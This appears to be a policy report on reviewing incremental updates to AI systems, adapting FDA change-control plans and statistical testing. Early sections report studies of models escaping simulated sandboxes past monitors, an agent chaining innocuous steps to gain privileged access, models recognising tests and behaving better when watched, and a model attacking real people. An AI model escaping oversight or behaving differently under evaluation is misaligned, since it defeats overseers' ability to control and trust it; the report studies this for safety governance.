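AISI's results show how two safeguards can depend on each other. Researchers asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. However, the model refused to try in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16 of every 100 runs in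 the weakest one ended in an undetected escape. A fine-tune that removed the refusals could raise this to 45 without making the model better at escaping or the monitor worse at catching it.

Tools and memory can combine in a similar way. Barrett and colleagues describe an agent that gains privileged access by linking steps that would not set off an alarm individually, such as reading a file, calling a service and changing a setting. They conclude that memory, prompts and scaffolds can supply some of the stealth and awareness that Google DeepMind's tests looked for in the model alone.

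The developer should test the final configuration as a whole, even after classifying each change separately. The separate results still help engineers find the cause if the combined system fails. A developer could also release the changes in small groups, which makes faults easier to trace but lengthens the schedule. Interactions between the groups may still appear later.

### Harms without a known frequency

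The adapted questions lack the numerical limits that nuclear engineers can sometimes use. Those limits require known failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves, and no such rates exist for the weights of a language model.

Counting failures in use is not a practical way to detect small increases in rare harms. Suppose an agent causes a serious harm in one job out of 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase in that rate, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer would need roughly 16 million jobs with each version. By then the old version would have caused the harm about 1,600 times.

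Developers have to rely on substitute measures, such as the share of harmful requests a model answers or how often it leaves a test sandbox. They can use these to detect a change, but not to measure how much the real risk has changed. Barrett and colleagues judged that Google DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked the stealth of a human expert on the tested tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment.

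Without frequencies, a cautious engineer may treat every small drop in a score as a yes and send trivial changes for review, much as happened under the nuclear rule before 1999. Developers can reduce this problem by deciding before a test how large a drop counts as a yes, and by allowing only smaller drops for more severe harms. These limits would still be a judgement, and the independent checker should be able to challenge them.

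### Models that recognise tests

A comparison between an old and a new version is reliable only if the test affects both in the same way. Let T be the rate of misbehaviour in tests, U the rate in real use, and b the difference that being in a test makes. Then

T_new − T_old = (U_new − U_old) + (b_new − b_old).

A test correctly measures the difference between two versions of a system if recognising the test shifts both versions' results by the same amount, even if that amount is large. But if the new version recognises tests more often, or reacts to them more strongly, a developer may mistake the larger shift for an improvement in real behaviour.

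In some tests, models now very often recognize that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, December 2026) discusses the problem, and 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. It did not necessarily behave differently in all of those runs, since a model can consider the possibility and then ignore it. Still, a developer can hardly assume that a model won't notice it is being tested.

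A small experiment shows how much this can distort a comparison. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude Fable a task with a tempting shortcut, and sometimes added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.1's use of the shortcut from 57% to 53%, and Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. The new version therefore looked better by 23 percentage points without the line and by 46 with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested only one task, and calls the result very tentative, but it is a good example of b changing between versions.

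Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI researchers compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the added line told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hinted at its purpose.

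A mistaken belief about a test can also lead a model to do real harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked real people. In simulated replays of the situation, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model seems to have thought nothing was real.

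A developer can estimate how sensitive each version is to being tested by running the same test with and without a statement of the test's purpose. The baseline record could include a measure of what Cheema calls "evaluation invariance", which is behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model thinks it is being tested. If the new version reacts to the statement much more strongly than the old one, the test method has become less valid, so the change needs at least a partial review even if scores have improved. Records of real use are a useful second source of evidence, but a developer has none for an unreleased version.

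### When a system counts as new

If a system changes enough, reviewing the changes one by one stops making sense, and the developer should start again with a new baseline. Developers and regulators could decide whether a system has changed that much by looking at where the weights came from, what the system can do, or whether the old safety case still holds.

A distilled copy is a hard case for all three. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs, often to get a smaller and cheaper version. The copy may start from fresh weights and still behave much like the original. Another hard case is an unchanged model with new permissions, such as the coding agent after it gets the payment tool.

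| Test for a new system | Distilled copy | Unchanged model with new permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Descent of the weights | New, unless imitation counts as descent | The same |
| Capability | The same, if it scores alike | The same if tests cover only the model, but possibly new if they include the tools |
| The old safety case | New, if claims about training or refusals no longer hold | New, if the permissions break an important assumption |

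Descent is the easiest test to apply because an engineer can check which weights a developer started from. European law uses something similar when it treats a developer's later work as part of the same model's life cycle. Descent helps decide who is responsible for a model, but it is a poor guide to whether the model needs a new review. Under this test, a coding agent would stay in its old category after it received a payment tool, as would a model transformed by years of fine-tuning. The test would also classify a faithful copy as new if it was trained from different weights.

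Capability is a more relevant criterion for new review, and Anthropic uses it when it asks whether a model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. But a capability test could miss weaker refusals in a distilled copy that matches the original's coding scores, because the developer trained the copy to imitate good code and never showed it a harmful request. When a change gives a model new permissions, the result depends on whether testers let the model use its tools, so a developer could avoid a review by testing the model without them.

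The third test works better in both cases. Anthropic's August report relies partly on the claim that the specific processes Anthropic used to train its models are somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden, pervasive misalignment. That claim would not automatically apply to a copy made by a different process. Lee and colleagues accept arguments from similarity between systems but warn that such arguments weaken as the systems diverge. A developer could keep the claims that still hold for the copy and gather new evidence for the rest.

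New permissions are easier to judge. The coding agent's safety case assumed that nothing would affect the outside world until a person had accepted the work, and the payment tool makes that assumption false. European law is similar for high-risk systems. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists a move from "decision support" to "automated decision" among the changes of purpose that require a new conformity assessment. A business could make that move by letting an unchanged model act on its own recommendations.

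The weakness of this test is that the developer writes the safety case, and a vague one is hard to contradict. Google DeepMind claimed that its model could not cause severe harm but did not define severe harm, so Barrett and colleagues had to supply their own definition. Recording fewer assumptions also leaves fewer that a change could break. The independent checker should therefore be able to reject a baseline if no possible test result would count against its assumptions. Capability tests are still a useful backstop. If a system performs far better than its baseline on dangerous tasks and no recorded assumption has failed, the developer has probably left one out.

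## Approving a set of changes in advance

A developer that fine-tunes its coding agent every week would have to repeat much the same review each time. The FDA lets medical device makers avoid some of this repetition through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission.

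### The law and the three parts of a plan

The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and authorised the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave these plans a firm legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section exempts changes that follow an authorised plan from the usual supplement or new 510(k).

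The current advice for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It is not binding, although the underlying law is. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts of a plan as the FDA's December 2024 edition, which sets them out in detail.

In the description of modifications, the maker lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device.

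The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers how the maker will collect new data, which parts of the model engineers may retrain, which tests the model must pass and with what scores, and how the maker will release the update and inform users. Engineers must not train the model on the test data, because the model could then score well without having improved.

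The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how one change might affect another.

### What a plan cannot include

By law, every change in the plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also wants the plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. In one of the FDA's examples, a program helps doctors assess skin lesions from photographs. The plan lets the maker extend the program to smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker needs a new submission to add heat-sensing cameras or to offer the program directly to patients, who might misunderstand the results.

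The FDA has not always drawn this line clearly. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* (2024) criticises a separate draft for medical devices in general, in which the FDA said a plan should not cover a change involving arrhythmia alarms in hospitals. The post finds no new risk in the change as the FDA described it, and no clear reason to exclude it.

If a change is not in the plan, the maker must follow the ordinary rules, which will often require a new submission. If a listed change fails its tests, the maker must record the failure and must not release the change. It may repeat the tests only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

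The maker must also follow the planned method exactly. In another FDA example, the maker of ventilator software retrains it as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard. The maker then needs a new submission, even though the plan covered the change itself. A maker that departs from its plan is generally selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission too.

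### An X-ray example with numbers

In one FDA example, software flags chest X-rays that may show a misplaced feeding tube, so that radiologists look at them first. The maker plans to retrain the software and make it work with more X-ray machines. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the figures below are invented.

Sensitivity is the share of misplaced tubes that the software flags. Specificity is the share of correctly placed tubes that it does not flag. Suppose the plan sets minimums of 85% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity. Since luck can raise a test score, the lower end of each measure's 95% confidence interval must reach its minimum.

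The maker has a fixed test set of 1,000 X-rays, 400 of which show a misplaced tube. All 1,000 come from machines the FDA has already authorised, so they cannot show how well the software works on new ones. The plan therefore requires another fixed set of the same size for each new machine.

| Test images | Misplaced tubes flagged | Lower end | Correct tubes left unflagged | Lower end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
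| Existing machines | 362 of 400 (90.5%) | 87% | 522 of 600 (87%) | 84% | Pass |
| New machine A | 364 of 400 (91%) | 88% | 510 of 600 (85%) | 82% | Pass |
| New machine B | 352 of 400 (88%) | 84% | 516 of 600 (86%) | 83% | Fail |

The maker can release the retrained software for the existing machines and machine A. On machine B, the software flagged 88% of misplaced tubes, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 84%. The maker cannot keep adding images until the software passes on machine B, because the plan fixed the size of the test in advance.

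### A real update

Fibresolve is a program that analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker updated it under an authorised plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study from the maker, compared the old and new versions on the same 300 patients. The update was substantial, adding a second neural network and using the patient's age, sex and a breathing measurement as well as the scan. For patients without the breathing measurement, the software used the old version.

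The new version had to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also had to be non-inferior to the old version, meaning that the test had to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more. The new version found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the old version, so sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Both gains could be due to chance, but the results ruled out a drop of 10 points or more.

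This is good evidence that the update did not make Fibresolve much worse. But a 10-point margin is generous for a program that finds 41% of cases, because a loss that large would mean missing almost a quarter of the patients it used to find. A developer or regulator that approves a plan should therefore check the margins as closely as the list of changes.

### Devices that update themselves

In these examples, people can look at the test results before a change affects patients. The FDA also accepts proposals for devices that install changes automatically, which it calls continuous learning. It regards them as more complex and suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go. It encourages makers to discuss such plans with its reviewers before applying.

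An update can be global, changing every copy of a device, or local, changing only the copies at one hospital or for one patient. A maker might make local updates to ventilator software, for example, by retraining it separately for each hospital. Automatic local updates are probably the hardest to check, because each hospital may have its own version, and a small hospital may have too few patients for a reliable test.

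### How many devices have plans

Most AI medical devices do not have a plan for changes approved in advance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found such plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices (16.7%) that the FDA authorised in 2024. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, where makers can often test a new version on stored images. According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025. It authorised many of them before these plans were common.

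There is much less evidence on the quality of the plans. The 2024 count does not show how many makers have used their plans or whether the updates helped patients. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that outsiders have also found it hard to learn what the plans permit. One exception is Apple's feature for detecting irregular heart rhythms on its watch. Its public summary describes a list of software changes that defines "the region of potential changes" to the algorithms, and a protocol for testing them. The FDA now recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods and the required performance.

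A plan takes a lot of work to prepare, and the maker may never carry out some of the changes in it. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, questioned whether plans would get updates out faster. In Europe, the AI Act exempts changes planned in advance but does not specify how detailed the plan must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

### Generative AI devices in 2026

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the agency says is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

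The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices considers testing a device's medical knowledge and safety before release, then repeating the tests after a change. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a predetermined plan as one way to organise this. The FDA also asks what should happen when a device relies on another company's language model and that company updates it. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible safeguards.

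The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, strongly favours this because a study before release tests only one version, which the maker may soon replace. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has been reluctant to do this in practice, even though earlier guidance allowed it.

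Lenz also points out that a generative device may change continuously or drift without any distinct modification, and that the FDA has not explained how makers should set pass marks when a device's answers vary. An AI developer writing a plan for a frontier model would face both problems.

### A plan for a coding agent

The outline below applies the FDA's three parts to the coding agent from the earlier example, which works in a sandbox with a file editor, a test runner and 2 million tokens per job. The outline is an untested proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

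| Part of the system | Changes the plan permits | Changes that need a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Up to 20,000 code repairs that customers accepted and agreed to share, after a scan for insecure code | Other kinds of work, or material about attacking computers |
| Fine-tuning method | Training a small adapter on the approved weights to imitate the repairs | Reinforcement learning, or a new base model |
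| Tools | Tools that only read or analyse files inside the sandbox | Internet access, spending, passwords or access to live systems |
| Run-time budget | Up to 6 million tokens and one attempt per job | A larger budget, more attempts or several agents working together |
| Safeguards | Extra checks that leave the existing ones in place | Removing, replacing or loosening a check |

The plan should define classes of tools by what they can affect. For example, the permitted class would include a tool that searches a stored copy of a programming manual, but not one that looks up the same manual online, because online access would give the agent a way out of the sandbox.

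The larger token budget is probably the easiest change to approve in advance. The developer can run the hacking tests with all 6 million tokens before the plan takes effect. If the agent fails with that budget, it is unlikely to do much better with a smaller one, so one round of tests supports approving every budget up to the limit.

Each update would have to pass the following tests. The developer would run them with the newest adapter, all the permitted tools and the full budget, because the changes might be more dangerous together.

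- The agent gives no more than 30 unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful requests. The approved version gave 20.
- It solves no more than 5 of 100 hacking tasks.
- The monitor catches at least 95% of 400 planted attempts to leave the sandbox, and does not miss every attempt of any one kind.
- On questions unrelated to programming, the agent misbehaves no more often than the approved version, within a margin set in advance.
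- Telling the agent the purpose of a test does not change its behaviour much more than it changed the approved version's.

People outside the training team should keep the test questions and limit how many times the developer can take the test. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer trains 20 such versions and releases one that passes, the chance of releasing an unsafe version is 64%, assuming the results are independent. With a limit of three attempts, the chance is 14%.

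The developer's permission to make these changes would end after 12 months, or earlier if any of the following happened:

- Two updates in a row fail a safety test.
- An updated version contributes to a serious incident.
- The agent solves a kind of hacking task that the approved version never solved.
- An assumption in the safety case no longer holds, for example because someone publishes a way around the agent's refusals.

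An unexpected new ability is a bigger problem for a frontier model than for most medical devices. In one FDA example, software that detects when a patient becomes unstable can also predict instability after it is retrained. The maker needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability. A frontier developer cannot control a new hacking ability by leaving it out of its advertising, because users may discover it.

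A developer's own safety committee could approve such a plan today. If the developer published the plan, outsiders could still check the developer's updates against definite limits instead of a promise to reassess "significant" changes.

### Learning without separate releases

A system that learns in use may never have a finished update to test. The developer could create one by letting a copy of the coding agent learn from each day's jobs while customers continue to use the last version that passed the planned tests. The developer would approve the learning process in advance, and each night a program would run the tests on the copy and put it into service only if it passed. The main disadvantage is that customers would wait a day for the improvements.

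An agent that changes during one job and uses what it has learned in the next is harder to control, because tests can find a problem only after the agent has started to use the change. If the agent does n jobs between tests and becomes unsafe at a random point, it will do about n/2 unsafe jobs on average before the next test, and up to n at worst.

Suppose the agent does 10,000 jobs a day and the developer will accept at most 100 unsafe jobs. The developer would have to test the agent after every 100 jobs, or 100 times a day. If each round included 1,000 harmful requests, the agent would answer ten test requests for every real job. With the nightly copy, one round a day would be enough.

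Separate memories for different customers resemble the FDA's local updates. An agent with 500 customers could have 500 different memories, and testing one would reveal little about the others. The plan could allow the agent to store facts about a customer's code but not instructions, and require it to delete each entry after 90 days.

The developer could also run a short test on each memory. A test with 50 harmful requests would have a 99.5% chance of exposing a memory that made the agent answer 10% of such requests unsafely, but it could easily miss one that made it answer 2% unsafely. The developer would need to combine results from many customers to detect a small decline in safety across customers.

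Early plans should exclude live updates to the weights, because unwanted behaviors can accumulate there and are hard to remove. The nightly copy would provide much of the benefit with less risk.

### Can a general-purpose model have a plan?

The main objection is that approval in advance requires a bounded purpose and predictable effects. Fibresolve answers one medical question, so its maker can compare each answer with a diagnosis. Nobody can list everything that people might ask a general-purpose model to do. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA says that even medical devices that use generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. Emergent misalignment also shows that limiting the training data does not limit what the model learns from it.

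A narrow plan avoids part of this problem. The outline above covers one coding agent, with fixed limits on its tools, budget and customers, so the developer has to show only that the harms in its safety case remain unlikely. This argument is most convincing for tools and budgets, because the sandbox limits what the agent can affect. It is less convincing for fine-tuning, so the outline requires tests on subjects unrelated to code. If those tests turn out to miss serious faults, the developer should remove fine-tuning from the plan.

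Another reply is that a regulator can approve the developer's process for making and testing changes without predicting every effect. The FDA's discussion paper compares generative devices to doctors, who pass exams, work under supervision and face periodic reassessment but are not tested on every case they might meet. The NRC's 2026 proposal to let companies adopt new methods of analysis also relies on approving a process. The comparison with doctors has a weakness, since a model's behaviour can change after a few hours of fine-tuning, while a doctor's character rarely changes so quickly. Frequent retesting would reduce this problem if the tests measured the right things.

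Approving a process also requires someone who can inspect it and enforce the rules. The FDA must reject a plan for a high-risk device if the maker's manufacturing controls do not meet the agency's quality requirements. A frontier developer that approved its own process would face no similar check. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment. A plan could make such a weakness more harmful, because a fault that the tests cannot detect could pass in every update until the permission ends, without the new chance to notice it that each separate review gives people. An outside reviewer could reduce this risk by running new tests on a random sample of updates, without disclosing the tests to the developer in advance.

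## Keeping many small changes from adding up

A coding agent that changes every week will have had about 50 updates after a year. Each update may pass a comparison with the version before it, yet the last version may be far more dangerous than the one that was approved. If a system starts with risk R₀ and each change raises the risk by a fraction r, the risk after n changes is

R = R₀ × (1 + r)^n.

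With r = 5% and n = 50, the risk rises to about 11.5 times its starting level, so a chance of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 870.

This calculation assumes that every change makes the system riskier. If half the changes raised the risk by 5% and half lowered it by 5%, the final risk would be slightly below the starting one. But there is some reason to expect changes to raise risk on balance, since developers mostly choose changes that make a system more useful or cheaper, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve refusals.

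Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn. A safety score that combined refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and finally 24.9. They then repeated the sequence with a method that steers training away from the parts of the weights most important for safety, and adds safety training if refusals fall more than 5% below the original level. The decline was much slower, but it did not stop:

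| After training on | Safety score | Loss since previous version | Loss since original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 91.4 | – | – |
| Medicine | 89.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Law | 87.1 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Programming | 85.2 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| Finance | 83.4 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Science | 81.6 | 1.8 | 9.8 |

If a developer allowed a loss of 5 points, all five updates would pass a comparison with the previous version, but the third would fail a comparison with the original.

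Commercial models do not decline this steadily. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Misconduct fell in five families and rose in four, by as much as 22.8 percentage points. A developer therefore can't assume later improvements will cancel earlier losses.

### Non-inferiority margins

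Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. It can arise from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The margin is needed because no trial can prove that two treatments are exactly equal. The new treatment passes if even the unfavourable end of the confidence interval stays within the margin.

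*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, describes how losses build up from one trial to the next. One trial shows that drug B is not worse than drug A by more than an allowed margin, and another shows the same for drug C against drug B, but nobody compares C with A. If each new drug kept only half of its predecessor's benefit, the third successor would have an eighth of the original benefit. The paper recommends basing the margin partly on the trials that first compared the older drug with a placebo.

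Regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of the old one's effect and also to stay within a clinically acceptable loss, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. The narrower of the two margins applies. The rule of preserving half the effect would be far too loose for AI safeguards. Suppose a model without safeguards answers 60% of harmful requests and the approved version answers 2%. Under that rule, a new version could answer 31%. The margin should depend on how much extra harm is tolerable.

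An insensitive test can also make a worse version look acceptable. *Through the looking glass* explains that a non-inferiority trial may succeed because it could not distinguish a good treatment from a bad one. If two versions of a model both recognise a safety test and behave well, the new one will pass even if it is worse in real use. European drug regulators suggest including a placebo group as a check where this is ethical. An AI developer could test a copy of the model with its refusals removed. If that copy also looked safe, the test could not detect a loss of refusals.

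Comparing each update with the original version catches slow decline, and comparing it with the previous version prevents the loss of gains made since the original. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe an update to Fibresolve that had to pass both comparisons, since its accuracy targets were the ones set for the original device.

### Simulations of bio-creep

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates a company that repeatedly proposes new versions of a diagnostic program. An automatic policy approves or rejects each version using newly collected patient data. A version is acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one improves.

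| Policy | Which versions it approves | Errors it controls over the whole series |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | All of them | None |
| Fixed | Only the first | Avoids every bad update, but also every good one |
| Reset | Those acceptable compared with the last approved version | None |
| Baseline | Those acceptable compared with the first version | None |
| BAC | Those acceptable compared with every version approved so far | Expected number of bad approvals in a recent period |
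| BABR | The same as BAC, with error limits that relax after proven improvements | Bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements |

BAC stands for "bad approval count" and BABR for "bad approval and benchmark ratios". A bad approval is the approval of a version that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. BABR counts proven improvements instead of approvals because a company could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two equally good versions.

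In the first simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on either sensitivity or specificity and gained 1.25 on the other, with the loss alternating between the two. Reset approved about nine such updates, and both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. Baseline, BAC and BABR kept both near 78%.

Baseline failed in a different simulation, where the first version scored only about 70% on both measures. The proposed updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Almost any update beat the first version, so Baseline approved about 42 of them, including many that lost earlier gains. It finished at 75%, compared with 80% for Reset, BAC and BABR.

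The main drawback of the stricter policies was delay. When the company kept retraining its program on more data, specificity ended at about 95% under both BAC and Blind. But improvements took longer to get approved under BAC, so average specificity over the whole period was 86%, compared with 93% under Blind.

These policies also assume fairly stable conditions. When the best version kept changing with the patient population, BAC ended at 63%, below the 77% of a program that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy that learns how readily to approve updates and can have the program decline to make a prediction. Its guarantee still requires a limit on how fast conditions change, and attackers who invent new ways around a language model's refusals may exceed that limit.

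The simulations show how an approval policy can fail, but not how often real products decline this way. Field evidence on repeated retraining is limited. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) found reported updates for 101 of 416 AI medical devices, and reported retraining on new data for only six.

### Error budgets for self-improving agents

Later researchers have applied similar statistics to agents that edit their own prompts, memory and tools. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give a whole series of changes one error budget. Suppose a developer accepts a 5% chance of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement. The error rate allowed for test number k could be

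α_k = 0.05 / [k(k + 1)].

The first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of passing a bad change, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, so the total never exceeds 5% however many tests follow. Failed attempts also use up part of the 5%, and restarting the system must not reset the count of tests. Otherwise a developer could keep trying until a bad change passed by luck.

The drawback is that later changes need much stronger evidence. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, ran agents through 30 rounds of self-editing on question-answering and coding tasks. Two strict methods, of the kind Wu and colleagues proposed, accepted only three changes in total across all the runs. A simple rule that kept any edit with a higher score accepted many more, but 45.6% of the edits it accepted brought no real improvement.

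Gao and colleagues' method, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad changes among those it accepts. Under TRUST, the share of accepted changes that brought no real improvement fell to 2.8%, and the agents gained slightly more overall than under the simple rule. However, the formal guarantee covers only changes that lose at least 10 percentage points against the current version. Smaller losses could therefore add up, although they hardly did in these experiments.

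Limiting the share of bad changes makes sense for ordinary performance, where a later update can repair a mistake. It is less suitable for severe harms. If 3% of 100 accepted changes are bad, the developer has released three bad changes, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### How much testing a series needs

Small losses are extremely hard to measure one at a time. To distinguish a failure rate of p₁ from one of p₂, the number of trials needed for each version is roughly

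n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. At those rates, a developer needs about 2,300 trials per version to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

Detecting a 5% increase in the same risk, from 1% to 1.05%, would take about 640,000 trials per version. But if every change increases the risk by 5%, it doubles after about 15 changes, and detecting the difference from the original takes only about 2,300 trials per version. After 50 changes, it takes roughly 80. Testing against the original can therefore reveal a decline that is too small to notice from one change to the next, which is the strongest practical reason to keep that version.

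Measuring the rate of a rare failure requires many trials, even without a comparison. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Zero failures in 30,000 trials gives an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000, and a single failure would raise that bound to about 1 in 6,300. At $1 per trial, testing 50 versions this way would cost $1.5 million, and a long agent task can cost much more than $1.

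Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on a harmless update, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

The developer could lower the rate to 0.25% per test, which keeps the total below 5%. But each test would then need about 4,400 trials per version instead of 2,300 to have the same chance of detecting a doubling. An approach that needs fewer trials is to use the 5% rate for a first check and repeat any failed test on new questions, provided that the developer decides on this rule beforehand.

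Engineers may also be tempted to watch the results and stop when they look good, which makes errors more likely under the usual statistics. Newer methods avoid this problem by using e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) likens an e-value to the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis, and the guaranteed limit on the error rate holds however often engineers check the results.

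### Reused tests

Using the same test for every update makes versions easy to compare, but the developer gradually learns what passes. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tried 50 changes on one small test set. The original program was already the best possible. The developer learned only whether each version had passed, but still got at least one inferior version approved in 75% of runs. Accuracy appeared to rise in the tests, but on average it had fallen.

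Dividing an error budget among all the tests reduced the chance of a bad approval to the intended 10%. In a second simulation, where most changes were good, the simplest way of dividing the budget led to two approved updates on average. A more efficient method led to 5.5, partly because the developer had specified in advance how it expected to update the program. So a predetermined change control plan could make testing more efficient as well as reduce paperwork.

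Language models can also memorize a benchmark's tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes audits in which Kimi K3.1 stated requirements from a benchmark's hidden tests in 23% of its attempts, although nobody had given it those requirements, while its predecessor never did. A developer comparing the two models on that benchmark could mistake memorization for an improvement in ability.

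Reusing a test does not always cause serious problems. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites a study of more than 100 Kaggle prediction competitions that found little severe overfitting to the hidden test data. Most entrants were probably trying to build good models rather than exploit every weakness of the test. But a developer under pressure to release, or an automated system that proposes thousands of edits, may search harder for any change that passes.

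New questions avoid this problem but may be easier or harder than the old ones. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), a paper by FDA scientists, suggests running both the old and new versions on the new test. Suppose the old version scored 60% on last year's questions and the new one scores 80% on this year's. If the old version also scores 80% on this year's questions, the model has not improved. An AI developer can also run the original version on the new test.

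### Changes that interact

Safety may not decline steadily as changes accumulate. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which models stayed stable through several steps of fine-tuning and then rapidly lost their safety. In such a case, a developer who extrapolated from the first few updates would expect the next one to be harmless.

An earlier change can also make a later one dangerous. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model to be fragile. It passed safety tests but became much less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. Neither testing the model before fine-tuning nor inspecting the data would have revealed the problem. Ordinary training may rarely produce such a model, but the experiment is another reason to test changes together.

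Safeguards can also weaken together without any of them failing its own test. Suppose an attack must get past a refusal, a filter and a monitor, and each lets 10% of attempts through. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 succeeds. Three updates then each weaken a different safeguard, so that all three let 15% through. The developer's rules allow each change, but attacks now succeed more than three times as often. The system as a whole therefore needs a limit, as does each safeguard.

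### Limits on the total

Accident reports are a poor way to detect a gradual decline in performance. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI, points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture such a decline because it is not a reportable event. Developers therefore need limits that apply before anything goes wrong.

| Remedy | How it limits accumulated change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
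| Total allowance | Caps the increase in risk since the original approval | Needs large tests, and may block a useful change late in the series |
| Reassessment on a fixed date | Catches new attacks and changes in use as well as updates | May come too late after a busy period, or too early after a quiet one |
| Reassessment after a set number of changes | Makes frequent updaters review more often | Encourages developers to bundle many edits into one "change" |
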